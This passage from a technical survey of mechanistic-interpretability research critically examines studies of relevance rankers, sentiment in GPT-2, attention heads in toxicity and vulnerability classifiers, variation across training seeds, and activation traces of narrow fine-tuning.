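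$$\text{score}\approx\sum_i\big(\beta_i r_i+\gamma_i M_i+\delta_i r_i M_i\big).$$

The last term multiplies rarity by soft term frequency, as BM25 does. On held-out pairs with queries of up to five tokens, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.816 with the model's scores, compared with 0.420 for tuned BM25. The formula therefore explains about two-thirds of the variance in the scores, and BM25 about 18%.

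The comparison with BM25 favours the formula, because the formula has many coefficients fitted by regression to the model's own scores, while BM25 has two settings. The formula also takes its inputs from inside the model. A stricter baseline would fit the same regression to 13 heads outside the matching group.

Lu and colleagues also tested the formula on 12 other collections, using the ten documents that BM25 ranked highest for each query. Because they fitted a new regression for each query length, the results show that the same parts are useful elsewhere, but not that one set of coefficients works across collections. The table gives median correlations with the model's scores. The last column is the mean nDCG@10, a measure of ranking quality that is 1 when the most relevant documents come first.

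| Method | Correlation of scores | Correlation of ranks | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM itself | | | 0.510 |
| Formula from its parts | 0.840 | 0.762 | 0.451 |
| BM25 | 0.457 | 0.464 | 0.527 |
| Regression on random features | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.350 |

Lu and colleagues report that the formula reaches 88% of MiniLM's ranking quality. But random features already reach 69%, because all the candidates come from BM25's top ten. The formula closes 63% of the gap between random features and MiniLM. BM25 ranked these documents slightly better than MiniLM did, so agreeing with the model does not necessarily mean ranking well.

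### What the account leaves out

The largest omission is the MLP blocks. The third run of path patching holds them at their original values, so an effect that travels from a matching head through an MLP block to a scoring head doesn't count as a direct connection. Using 100 pairs, the team found that the matching heads get their input mainly from the embeddings, with little from earlier attention or MLP blocks. They did not work out what the MLP blocks do between matching and scoring. The formula also uses only attention weights and ignores the content of the vectors the heads move.

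Lu and colleagues suggest that the unexplained third of the variance may come from MLP blocks, other attention heads, non-linear effects or knowledge from pretraining. They also note that other term-matching formulas resemble BM25, and the model may implement one of those instead. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that Lu and colleagues' study doesn't address how fine-tuning produces such behaviour. Running the same analysis on MiniLM before fine-tuning would show which heads already matched words.

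Independent work supports the central part of the account. In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) used a gradient-based method to rank the same model's heads by importance, averaged over several collections. Eight of the top ten were among Lu and colleagues' 13 matching heads, when about one would be expected by chance. Vast and colleagues also confirmed that relevance information gathers in the query tokens before it reaches [CLS] in the last few layers.

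However, Vast and colleagues found signs that MiniLM relies on evidence against relevance. Two heads, 3.8 and 9.9, linked query and document more strongly when the document was irrelevant. In another test, they blocked all attention except from [CLS] to itself and varied its weight. The predicted probability of relevance rose with that weight (correlation 0.92), which suggests that the model treats a document as relevant by default unless other tokens supply evidence against it. BM25 instead starts from zero and adds evidence for relevance. This test used only one query and one unrelated document, so it justifies further study but is not enough to correct the earlier account.

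### Sentiment in GPT-2

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, Hatua (2025) instead began with hypotheses about where the model processes sentiment. GPT-2 small had not been fine-tuned, so it had no sentiment label to measure. Hatua therefore trained a linear probe on the final-layer activations. The probe classified sentiment with 95% accuracy, and Hatua measured how patching each of the 12 layers changed its output.

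The results supported all four hypotheses about single words, such as "wonderful" and "terrible". Layers 0 to 3 had the largest effects, patching sentiment words had more effect than patching other words, and the effects varied much less with context in early layers (0.038) than in later layers (0.356).

The early peak would appear even if the early layers did no processing specific to sentiment. As with Falcon in the complaint classifier, patching the only word that differs must reproduce the whole effect at the input. In later layers, patching that word alone recovers less because attention has copied some of the information to other positions.

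Three further hypotheses concerned context, such as negation, sarcasm and intensifiers. Hatua tested them on 8,000 pairs of sentences and rejected all three:

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Effects of context peak in the middle layers | No type of context peaked in layers 4 to 7 |
| Different types of context use different layers | 13 of 15 types had the same three most important layers, 9 to 11 |
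| Effects spread across the layers | Layers 8 to 11 had 46% of the total effect, layers 4 to 7 had 39% and layers 0 to 3 had 15% |

The third rejection depends on how the hypothesis is worded. The methods section states the opposite hypothesis, that effects concentrate in specific layers, and the figures fit that version fairly well. The first two results also conflict. Seven types of context supposedly peak in layers 0 to 2, but if 13 of 15 depend most on layers 9 to 11, at most two could peak that early. Either the two results use different measures or one is wrong. The claim that context acts mainly in late layers is therefore tentative. The middle layers' 39% is also more than an equal share.

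### Why one mechanism came out tidier

The way Hatua read out sentiment probably explains part of the difference. Hatua used a probe on the last layer, so if a patch includes the position that the probe reads, a change in layer 11 reaches the probe with almost no further processing. This favours late layers. The probe may also rely on information that GPT-2 doesn't use to predict the next word, whereas MiniLM's relevance score is the output that the whole model was fine-tuned to produce.

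Studies that used the model's own predictions located negation elsewhere. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, measured how a negation changed the probability of a chosen next word, and traced the effect mainly to attention heads in layers 4 to 6 of the same model. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) also found that middle-layer attention mattered in two larger models. However, switching off the chosen GPT-2 heads reduced sensitivity to negation only on the study's template sentences, and slightly increased it on an outside test set.

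Researchers can also find a simple mechanism for sentiment if the inputs are narrow enough. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2 small film reviews that all followed one template, with an adjective and a verb that were both positive or both negative. They measured the difference between the logits of positive and negative next words, and used path patching to find a circuit of nine attention heads. Some heads copy sentiment from the adjective and verb to a later occurrence of "movie", and others read from all three positions and write to the last token, where the model makes its prediction.

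That simplicity came partly from the template. Tigges and colleagues used similar template sentences to find a sentiment direction in a larger model, Pythia-1.4b. Patching activations along this direction reversed the model's preference in 100% of new template examples but only 53.5% of phrases from real film reviews.

Lu and colleagues had two further advantages over Hatua. Their pairs varied quantities that a known formula defines, so they could check whether the parts combined as expected, whereas Hatua's types of context have no such formula. Hatua also patched whole layers, which can't reveal which heads or MLP blocks pass information to which others. The tasks differ in difficulty too. Attention compares tokens by design, so it is well suited to matching words. Reversing the meaning of "good" after "not" requires changing a vector according to its context, and Tigges and colleagues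 suspect that MLP blocks make much of this change.

For the complaint classifier, the analyst can path patch between the Falcon and Comet versions of a message, with the logit difference as the first receiver and each head and MLP block in turn as the sender. If this identifies a small set of heads and blocks, the analyst fits a regression that predicts the logits from their activations on one set of messages, then uses it to predict the logits for the billing messages, which cover an unfamiliar topic. Running the same regression on an equal number of randomly chosen heads and blocks gives the baseline that the MiniLM study lacked.

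## What studies of toxicity and software-vulnerability classifiers found

MiniLM's relevance score depends on several groups of attention heads, while some toxicity classifiers seem to rely much more on a single head. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) zeroed each head of four such classifiers in turn. They report that zeroing one head restored up to 70.4 points of accuracy on texts altered to mislead the classifier, but most of that gain comes from the mix of toxic and harmless texts in the test. A similar problem affects studies of models that detect security flaws in code.

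### One head on Jigsaw, no single head on ToxiGen

Furniturewala and Zubiaga fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base separately on 50,000 texts from each of two data sets, Jigsaw and ToxiGen. Jigsaw contains comments written by people, and ToxiGen contains statements that the language model GPT-3 wrote about 13 minority groups. The researchers then measured the effect of zeroing each of the 144 heads on 10,000 unaltered texts, half of them toxic. Layer and head numbers again start from 0.

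| Classifier | Accuracy | Most important head | Accuracy lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 78.35% | 9.5 | 5.03 points |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 79.88% | 6.1 | 11.58 points |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.40% | 11.2 | 0.55 points |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 85.98% | 4.1 | 0.54 points |

The paper concludes that the Jigsaw classifiers depend on a single bottleneck, while the ToxiGen classifiers spread processing over many heads because subtle hate speech requires more of it. The results for the two data sets clearly differ, but the explanation is less certain, because the ToxiGen result would fit equally well if the heads held redundant copies of the same information. Zeroing heads in pairs would help distinguish the two explanations.

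### What the 70.4 points consist of

For the second experiment, the team kept only altered texts that the classifier labelled wrongly. Its accuracy on them is therefore close to zero, and because there are only two labels, flipping a wrong prediction always corrects it. A useful baseline is a rule that gives every text the same label.

| Classifier | Altered texts | Points gained, one head zeroed | Points gained, five heads zeroed | Accuracy of the best constant answer |
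|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 5,026 | 50.5 | 84.9 | at least 88% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 2,415 | 70.4 | 76.7 | at least 76% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 5,116 | 23.6 | 34.1 | at least 50% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 4,496 | 23.5 | 38.9 | at least 50% |

The last column follows from the class counts. The altered Jigsaw texts came from a pool of 7,400 comments, of which 583 (7.9%) were toxic. Even if all 583 were among RoBERTa's 2,415 altered texts, the other 1,832, or 76%, would be harmless comments that the classifier now labels toxic. Always predicting "harmless" would correct all of these, which is more than zeroing one head corrects and about as many as zeroing five.

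A further experiment shows that zeroing the heads has much the same effect as this rule. Furniturewala and Zubiaga zeroed the two highest-ranked heads and varied the share of toxic texts in the test set from 10% to 90%. If this corrects a share $g_h$ of the altered harmless texts and $g_t$ of the altered toxic ones, the gain at a toxic share of $t$ is

$$(1-t)\,g_h+t\,g_t.$$

RoBERTa's gains on Jigsaw fall from 87.06 points when 10% of comments are toxic to 9.90 when 90% are, almost exactly matching the line for $g_h=0.97$ and $g_t=0.00$. Zeroing the heads therefore corrected nearly all the altered harmless comments and almost none of the altered toxic ones. For unaltered comments, the same calculation gives a loss of 41 points on toxic comments and a gain of about 3 on harmless ones. The table applies these estimates to 100 altered and 100 unaltered texts.

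| | 10 toxic, 90 harmless | 50 toxic, 50 harmless | 90 toxic, 10 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered: harmless texts corrected | 87 | 48 | 10 |
| Altered: toxic texts corrected | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unaltered: fewer toxic texts caught | 4 | 21 | 37 |
| Unaltered: more harmless texts cleared | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Published gain, altered texts | 87.06 points | 48.56 points | 9.90 points |
| Published cost, unaltered texts | 1.67 points | 19.53 points | 36.88 points |

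The intervention scores very well in the first column and very badly in the last, although its effect on each kind of text is the same in both. RoBERTa's accuracy was about 80% on balanced comments and 93% to 95% on the natural mix, which implies that it caught a little over 60% of toxic comments before the intervention. With the two heads zeroed, it would catch just over 20%. For BERT, the estimates are that the intervention corrects 74% of altered harmless comments and no altered toxic ones, and lowers accuracy on unaltered toxic comments by 21 percentage points.

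Furniturewala and Zubiaga ran this experiment to explain why zeroing the heads lowered performance by 5 to 12 points on balanced data but only 0.2 to 0.6 on the natural mix. They conclude that the Jigsaw heads are selective detectors of the toxic class, which agrees with the arithmetic. However, they present zeroing the heads as a defence that barely lowers performance, and describe the heads as complicit in the classifier's failures. The evidence doesn't show that the heads are complicit, because removing a head that pushes the classifier towards "toxic" would correct many harmless comments wrongly labelled toxic, whatever caused the error.

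Two controls would test whether the head is specifically connected to the alterations. One is to zero the head on unaltered comments that the classifier already gets wrong. The other is to leave the head intact and add a constant to the "harmless" logit, chosen so that the classifier misses as many unaltered toxic comments as it does with the head zeroed. If the constant corrects as many altered texts as zeroing the head does, then zeroing the head only moved the decision threshold.

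As a held-out check, the team split the altered texts in half, ranked the heads on one half, and tested them on the other. Zeroing one head gave 50.9% accuracy for BERT on Jigsaw and 71.6% for RoBERTa, close to the original results. The team is therefore unlikely to have picked a head that happened to suit one sample. But both halves have roughly the same mix of classes, so this check would not reveal a bias towards "harmless".

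The mix of toxic and harmless comments also complicates the paper's comparison of demographic groups. Zeroing two heads in the BERT Jigsaw classifier raised accuracy on altered comments by 49.7 points for comments about Black people and 90.0 points for comments about Hindus. The paper interprets such differences as unequal vulnerability, but they could also arise if a larger share of the altered comments about Hindus were harmless. The comparison therefore needs separate results for toxic and harmless comments in each group.

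Class bias explains less on ToxiGen, because a push towards one label can't correct both harmless and toxic texts. By the same calculation, zeroing the heads corrects 34% of harmless and 14% of toxic altered texts with BERT, and 26% and 40% with RoBERTa. The heads may help the alterations cause misclassifications, or many altered texts may lie so close to the decision boundary that almost any disturbance flips some predictions. Zeroing random heads of similar output size would help to decide between these explanations.

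An analyst could easily make the same mistake with the complaint classifier. Most mislabelled messages that name Falcon will be friendly messages labelled "complaint". Zeroing any head that supports "complaint" would correct many of them, so it would seem to remove the shortcut. The analyst should therefore report results separately for complaints and other messages, and include genuine complaints that name Comet. If the classifier starts to miss those too, the head was not specific to Falcon.

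### The same head on both data sets

Head 9.5 had the largest effect on altered texts in both BERT classifiers, and head 6.1 in both RoBERTa classifiers. These matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. If each classifier's top head were random, the chance of a match would be 1 in 144 for one pair and about 1 in 21,000 for both pairs.

The shared pretrained weights are a more likely source of the bottleneck than the architecture, to which Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute it. BERT-base and RoBERTa-base both have 12 layers of 12 heads, but their top heads differ. Both BERT classifiers started from the same weights, so head 9.5 may already have had a role that fine-tuning could use for either data set.

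Zeroing the head may instead have removed a constant that any classifier built on those weights needs. Mean ablation would test this, as would zeroing head 9.5 in a BERT classifier for an unrelated task, such as classifying film reviews.

Even if the head keeps its importance, it may not keep its function. Zeroing RoBERTa's top two heads pushed predictions towards "harmless" on Jigsaw but slightly towards "toxic" on ToxiGen. The paper itself suggests that head 6.1 supports "non-toxic" in the ToxiGen classifier. The most important heads for unaltered texts also differ between the data sets. (The paper's conclusion says that the heads important for unaltered and altered texts are disjoint, but its own results show the same head ranking first for both on Jigsaw.)

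### Llama Guard 2

The team extended the analysis to Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter decoder that Meta had fine-tuned for safety classification. It has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and the first word it generates, "safe" or "unsafe", is the label. The team did not train it further on ToxiGen.

The classifier was 69.2% accurate on 500 unaltered ToxiGen texts, half of them toxic. Zeroing the most important head, 13.18, lowered accuracy by 4.0 points, or 20 texts. On 1,000 altered texts, zeroing head 1.29 raised accuracy from 3.3% to 40.6%, and zeroing five heads raised it only to 43.5%. None of the ten most important heads for unaltered texts was among the ten most important for altered texts.

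The paper describes the two sets as fully decoupled, with the first in layers 7 to 14 and the second in layers 0 and 1. Four of the top five heads for altered texts fit this description, but four of the top ten are in layers 12 to 14, within the first set's range. The paper also suggests that the vulnerable head is closer to the input in larger, decoder-based models. This is a hypothesis at most, because it is based on only three models, which differ in size, design and training.

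The results are not broken down by class, so the 40.6% could come from a push towards one label. The altered texts came from a balanced set of 2,000, of which 1,609 misled the classifier. Always giving the more common correct label among those 1,609 would score at least 50%. The small gain from further heads also fits that explanation.

High overall accuracy can hide poor performance on one class. Llama Guard 2 had 90.5% accuracy on the original Jigsaw comments but detected only about 6.5% of the toxic ones, because its safety categories don't cover ordinary rudeness.

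### Vulnerability studies rarely examine fine-tuned classifiers

Software-vulnerability detection is a similar two-label task in which the text is program code. *Data and Context Matter* (2025) fine-tuned CodeBERT and two versions of UniXcoder, which are encoders with the same dimensions as BERT-base, and found them generally more effective than the decoders it tested. Three 2026 studies of how models judge code used other kinds of model, so their findings apply only indirectly to small fine-tuned classifiers like these.

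| Study | Models | Fine-tuned classifiers? |
|---|---|---|
| Al Atiiq and colleagues, May | Gemma-2-2B | No, according to the method section |
| Cichoń and Dmitruk, September | 68 models answering a prompt | No classification heads, though seven models had security training |
| Melo and colleagues, October | Eight models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters | No, only probes on frozen activations |

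Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, studied how Gemma-2-2B classifies 472 functions written in C or C++, half of them vulnerable. (The method section rules out fine-tuning, but the data statement mentions fine-tuned weights.) The main claim is that the model recognises safe coding patterns and calls code vulnerable when those patterns are absent. The evidence is a score for each attention head:

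$$I=(\bar m_{\text{vul}}-\bar m_{\text{safe}})+0.5\,(\bar H_{\text{safe}}-\bar H_{\text{vul}}).$$

Here $\bar m$ is the average of the head's largest attention weight, and $\bar H$ is the average entropy, which is high when attention spreads over many tokens. The study computed both from correctly classified functions. All five top-ranked heads, which the study calls "safety detectors", had negative scores, from −0.41 to −0.49, so their attention was more focused when the code was safe.

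Differences in code length alone could produce such scores. A head that spreads its attention evenly has an entropy of 4.6 over 100 tokens and 6.0 over 400. If the vulnerable functions had 400 tokens and the safe ones 100, this head would score −0.70 without detecting anything. The study's activation counts suggest that the vulnerable functions were longer. It counted 25,000 to 220,000 non-zero activations per layer for vulnerable functions and 5,000 to 15,000 for safe ones. Counts that large must cover many tokens, so they grow with the length of the code.

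The ablation results fit the claim poorly. They cover only functions that the model had originally classified correctly, so both accuracies start at 100%.

| Removed | Vulnerable code detected | Safe code cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| Head 0.2 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

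Head 0.2 is the only "safety detector" that the team zeroed. Zeroing it lowered vulnerability detection by 38.5 points, while the model still classified nearly all safe code as safe. If the head's inactivity indicated a vulnerability, zeroing it should have made the model flag more code.

The model's general lean towards "safe" explains much of the table. The published percentages fit a test set of 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If these were all the functions the model classified correctly before any ablation, it had correctly classified 35% of the vulnerable code and 94% of the safe code. A disturbance that weakens the evidence for "vulnerable" would then switch many predictions back to "safe". Removing layer 7 or layer 11 also made the model flag about a third of the safe functions as vulnerable, which this lean doesn't explain. Removing 20 random neurons for comparison would show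 whether the choice of the 20 neurons mattered.

### Scores that follow the number of flags

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) show in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* that a similar bias can dominate published accuracy scores. They test models on pairs made up of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. A model gets a pair right only if it flags the vulnerable function and not the repaired one. F1, the usual measure, counts each function separately.

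Suppose a model ignores the code and flags each function with probability $p$. Half of the functions it flags are vulnerable, and it finds a share $p$ of all vulnerable functions, so

$$F_1=\frac{2p}{1+2p},\qquad P(\text{pair right})=P(\text{pair reversed})=p(1-p).$$

| Share flagged | F1 | Pairs right | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.29 | 16% | 16% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 9% | 9% |
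| 100% | 0.67 | 0% | 0% |

F1 rises simply because the model flags more. Pairs right minus pairs reversed, which the paper calls the net score, stays at zero throughout.

The real results follow the same pattern. Across 42 combinations of seven models and six sets of pairs, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how often a model flagged both functions in a pair, but only 0.16 with how often it classified both correctly. On the largest set, GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 (0.67), but it flagged both functions in 82% of pairs and classified both correctly in 11%. Qwen3-coder had the lowest F1 (0.52) and classified both correctly in 10% of pairs.

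For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, 64 of the 68 models gave both functions in a pair the same answer more often than independent guessing would, which suggests that their answers depend on code that both versions share. The test shows each model one isolated function, and some flaws are visible only in the wider program, so it doesn't measure how well a model can find vulnerabilities when it can read and run a whole project.

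The paper also collects earlier results for fine-tuned detectors, which are the closest evidence on classifiers. LineVul, which builds on CodeBERT, had an F1 of 0.64 but got only 2% of pairs right. Flagging 89% of functions at random would give the same F1. By contrast, fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters labelled both functions safe in 84% to 88% of the PrimeVul pairs, and got 1.6% to 3.0% of the pairs right. Before trying to explain how such a detector recognises vulnerabilities, an analyst should check that it can tell a flawed function from its repaired version.

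### Why pairs are easier to read than single functions

A model's activations may separate the vulnerable and repaired versions of a function even when its verdict doesn't. In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) defined a "vulnerability direction" as the difference between the average activations of vulnerable and repaired functions. In most layers of the main model, the vulnerable version lay further along this direction than the repaired one in 87% to 88% of new pairs. The other groups of models averaged 83% to 86%.

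Probes did much worse on single functions. The best AUROC, the probability that a random vulnerable function scores higher than a random secure one, was about 0.65. A small non-linear probe did no better. Melo and colleagues conclude that vulnerability is more accessible in these models as a relation between two pieces of code than as a category.

A simpler account explains both figures. Each model processed the two functions separately, so neither activation can contain a comparison with the other. The comparison happens when the analyst subtracts them, which cancels everything the two versions share. Suppose scores along the direction are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, vulnerable code scores higher by $\delta$ on average, and the two scores in a pair have correlation $r$. Then

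$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right),\qquad P(\text{pair ordered correctly})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference of only $0.54\sigma$ gives an AUROC of 0.65. With $r=0.89$, plausible for two nearly identical functions, the same difference orders 87.5% of pairs correctly. Any property that a small edit changes slightly could show this gap.

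The direction may also reflect what repairs look like in general. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this and say that ruling it out would require comparable pairs from ordinary code changes. They corrected for length, because vulnerable functions in their main data set were 20% longer on average. The AUROC for single functions then stayed between 0.64 and 0.66 in all eight models. They give no corrected figure for pairs, where length can be more informative.

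In Cichoń and Dmitruk's data, the repaired function was longer in 87.5% of pairs, so always labelling the shorter function vulnerable would do as well as Melo and colleagues' direction did on their data. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore also tested their linear probes on 564 pairs with nearly equal lengths. The probes ordered a median of 78% correctly, compared with 64% for a baseline that used only word counts. By contrast, the written verdicts of the six models they examined most closely ordered 50% to 57% of all pairs correctly, counting ties as half.

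On 125 pairs in which the repair removed code, the median fell to 55%, close to guessing. The probes had apparently learned to recognise code that repairs add, such as an extra check, rather than vulnerability in general. Nobody has tested whether the models use this information. Cichoń and Dmitruk say this could be tested by changing the activations along the probe's direction and seeing whether the model's classification changes.

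The choice of probe also affects the results for single functions. Melo and colleagues reduced the activations to 50 principal components before training their probes, and report that using 100 components changed the AUROC by less than 0.01. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025), vulnerability probes generally did better without dimensionality reduction. An AUROC of 0.65 is therefore better understood as the result for one type of probe than as a limit on what the activations contain.

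## Whether findings hold for other seeds, data and larger models

Head 9.5 came first in both of Furniturewala and Zubiaga's BERT toxicity classifiers. It might not come first after retraining with another seed or on differently worded texts, and a larger model has no corresponding head 9.5. An analyst can test how far such a finding extends, but stronger claims require more runs.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

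In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the new classification head's random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, and on average two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs.

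The team then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" contains the same words as "The lawyer visited the doctor" but doesn't imply it. On such swapped pairs, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Some copies had evidently learned to rely on word overlap, while others took some account of word order, a difference that didn't show up on the ordinary test set.

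Accuracy can exaggerate such a difference if many swapped pairs lie near the decision boundary. But later evidence suggests that the difference between the copies goes beyond these borderline cases. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a finding that the copies that did well on these sentences and those that failed lie in separate loss basins, which are regions of weight space with low loss.

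Variation between runs also depends on model size. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports results from fine-tuning BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. With an unlimited test set, it would be an estimated 0.21 and 2.08. Most of the variation between BERT-base runs therefore comes from which test examples each run happens to get wrong, whereas some BERT-large runs really are worse than others.

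### Small early differences grow

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how easily a small change can lead training to a different solution. They trained a network for some time, copied it, and slightly changed the copy's weights. They then trained both versions on the same data in the same order, so any later difference came from that change.

To compare the results, they moved in a straight line from one set of final weights, $\theta$, to the other, $\theta'$, and measured how far the loss $\ell$ rose along the way:

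$$\text{barrier}=\max_{0<\alpha<1}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta'\big)-\alpha\,\ell(\theta)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')\Big].$$

If the two networks have losses of 0.10 and 0.12 and the loss peaks at 0.61 halfway between them, the barrier is 0.50. A barrier near zero means the networks lie in the same basin.

In an image classifier trained from random weights, changing a single weight at the start of training reliably produced a barrier, but the same change 0.5% of the way through had much less effect. Pretrained networks were far more stable, but fine-tuned BERT models still diverged, and more so when the change came early in fine-tuning. Longer pretraining didn't always help. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the BERT model with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. It also had the highest accuracy, 91%, compared with 84% for the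 model with the least pretraining.

These results fit McCoy and colleagues' experiment, in which the runs differed from the first step onward. An analyst who wants to measure variation between seeds should therefore restart fine-tuning from the pretrained weights each time. Copies branched from a half-finished run would probably look too similar. A barrier doesn't show which heads or layers differ, so the analyst still has to repeat the interventions on every copy.

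### How stable individual heads are

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, fine-tuned BERT-base with five seeds on each of nine tasks. For each run, they removed the heads and MLP blocks that seemed least important, as long as the model kept 90% of its performance. They measured how well the runs agreed on which heads survived using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was only 0.15 to 0.32. If half the heads survived in each run, these scores would mean that two runs agreed on about 58% to 66% of heads, compared with 50% by chance.

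The likely reason is that most heads had low importance scores, so the procedure could remove any of them with about equal success. A few important heads could still be stable. For most tasks, the parts that survived in all five runs made up only 10% to 26% of the model's weights, yet a network made of just those parts lost only about 10 points of performance on average. So a claim about one dominant head may hold across seeds even if a list of the 70 most useful heads doesn't.

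Head 9.5 starts as the same head in every fine-tuning run, because all runs begin with the same pretrained weights. But in models pretrained from different random weights, the head numbers within a layer are arbitrary. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-type decoders from scratch up to 50 times per design and matched each head to the one with the most similar attention weights in the same layer of another copy. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average similarity was about 1.0 in layer 1 but 0.70 in layer 5. The procedure keeps the best of eight matches, so even 0.70 overstates how often a head has a true counterpart. The residual stream was more stable than the heads, which is a reason to trust claims about directions in the stream more than claims about particular heads.

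In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) separates claims about what a part of a model does from claims about where it is. Trott examined heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia decoders of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds per size. These heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps in all four sizes, but their position varied much more than this timing. The finding that some head in the upper layers moves the product name to [CLS] is therefore more likely to hold for another pretrained model than the finding that head 9.5 does so. An analyst can check this with the MultiBERTs, a published set of BERT models pretrained with different seeds.

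### How many seeds a claim needs

Suppose one head has the largest effect on the Falcon shortcut in 7 of 10 complaint classifiers. If every run picked its top head at random from 144, this would practically never happen. But ruling out pure chance says little about how often the head would come first in further runs. With $k$ successes in $n$ runs and $\hat p=k/n$, a 95% interval for the true share is

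$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

| Runs in which the head came first | Plausible share of all runs |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 57% to 100% |
| 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| 21 of 30 | 52% to 83% |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 78% |

Coming first in seven out of ten runs is not enough to claim that the head usually comes first, because a head that came first in half of all runs would still do so in at least seven out of ten 17% of the time. About 30 runs would be enough to support the claim if the share stayed at 70%. At the training speed assumed earlier, they would take about nine hours.

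The number of runs needed depends on the claim. One run is enough to show that a BERT classifier *can* route the shortcut through this head. To claim that it happens in at least 95% of runs, the analyst needs 59 runs without an exception, which would occur only about 5% of the time if the true rate were 95% ($0.95^{59}\approx0.05$). Five runs, the minimum suggested earlier, can expose large variation but can easily miss a rare outcome. If one run in ten works differently, a set of five will include no such run 59% of the time.

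The analyst should also choose the head on one set of runs and count its successes on new ones. Otherwise the count will tend to be too high, because the head may have been chosen for doing well by chance in the first set.

Ranks can also hide the size of a head's effect. In the seven runs where the head ranks first, it might account for about 40% of Falcon's effect on the logits. In the other three, it might rank second with 38%, which would suggest nearly the same mechanism in all ten runs. Or it might account for only 2% in those three, while another head accounts for most of the effect. The analyst should report the size of the effect in every run.

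### Variation between texts

A head's rank can change even when the model stays the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a component's measured effect varies greatly between inputs. As a result, methods that combine these effects into a circuit, a set of connected components responsible for a behaviour, can produce very different circuits after small changes to the data or settings.

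Using more texts can reduce this sampling error, but it can't remove real differences between types of text. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) separate the two in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. A new estimation method made circuits more stable across batches of similar prompts, but rephrasing the prompts still changed the circuit because different templates tended to activate different parts of the model.

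For the complaint classifier, the analyst can split the message pairs in half and rank the heads on each half. If the top head differs between halves of the same run, the analyst needs more message pairs before trying more seeds. The analyst can then test whether the same heads matter when the messages are reworded. A head that matters only when the name follows "My" is part of a narrower mechanism than a head that matters wherever the name occurs.

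### Traces of narrow fine-tuning in larger models

Fine-tuning a larger generative model on one narrow subject can change its activations even on texts about something else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The training had taught them false facts, harmful advice, a liking for cats or a word-guessing game. The team ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated texts and calculated the average difference in the middle layer for each of the first five token positions $j$:

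$$\bar\delta_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_{i,j}^{\text{fine-tuned}}-h_{i,j}^{\text{original}}\big).$$

They interpreted this vector in two ways. First, they inserted it into the model's activations on a neutral prompt and looked at which words the model then predicted. Depending on the model and type of training, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were related to the fine-tuning subject. Second, they added the vector to the activations while the model wrote, which produced text resembling the fine-tuning data.

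To test whether these results were informative, the team gave them to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. GPT-5 could also send five prompts to the model and its original version. A second language model graded the answers. GPT-5 identified at least the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% without the activation results, even with 50 prompts.

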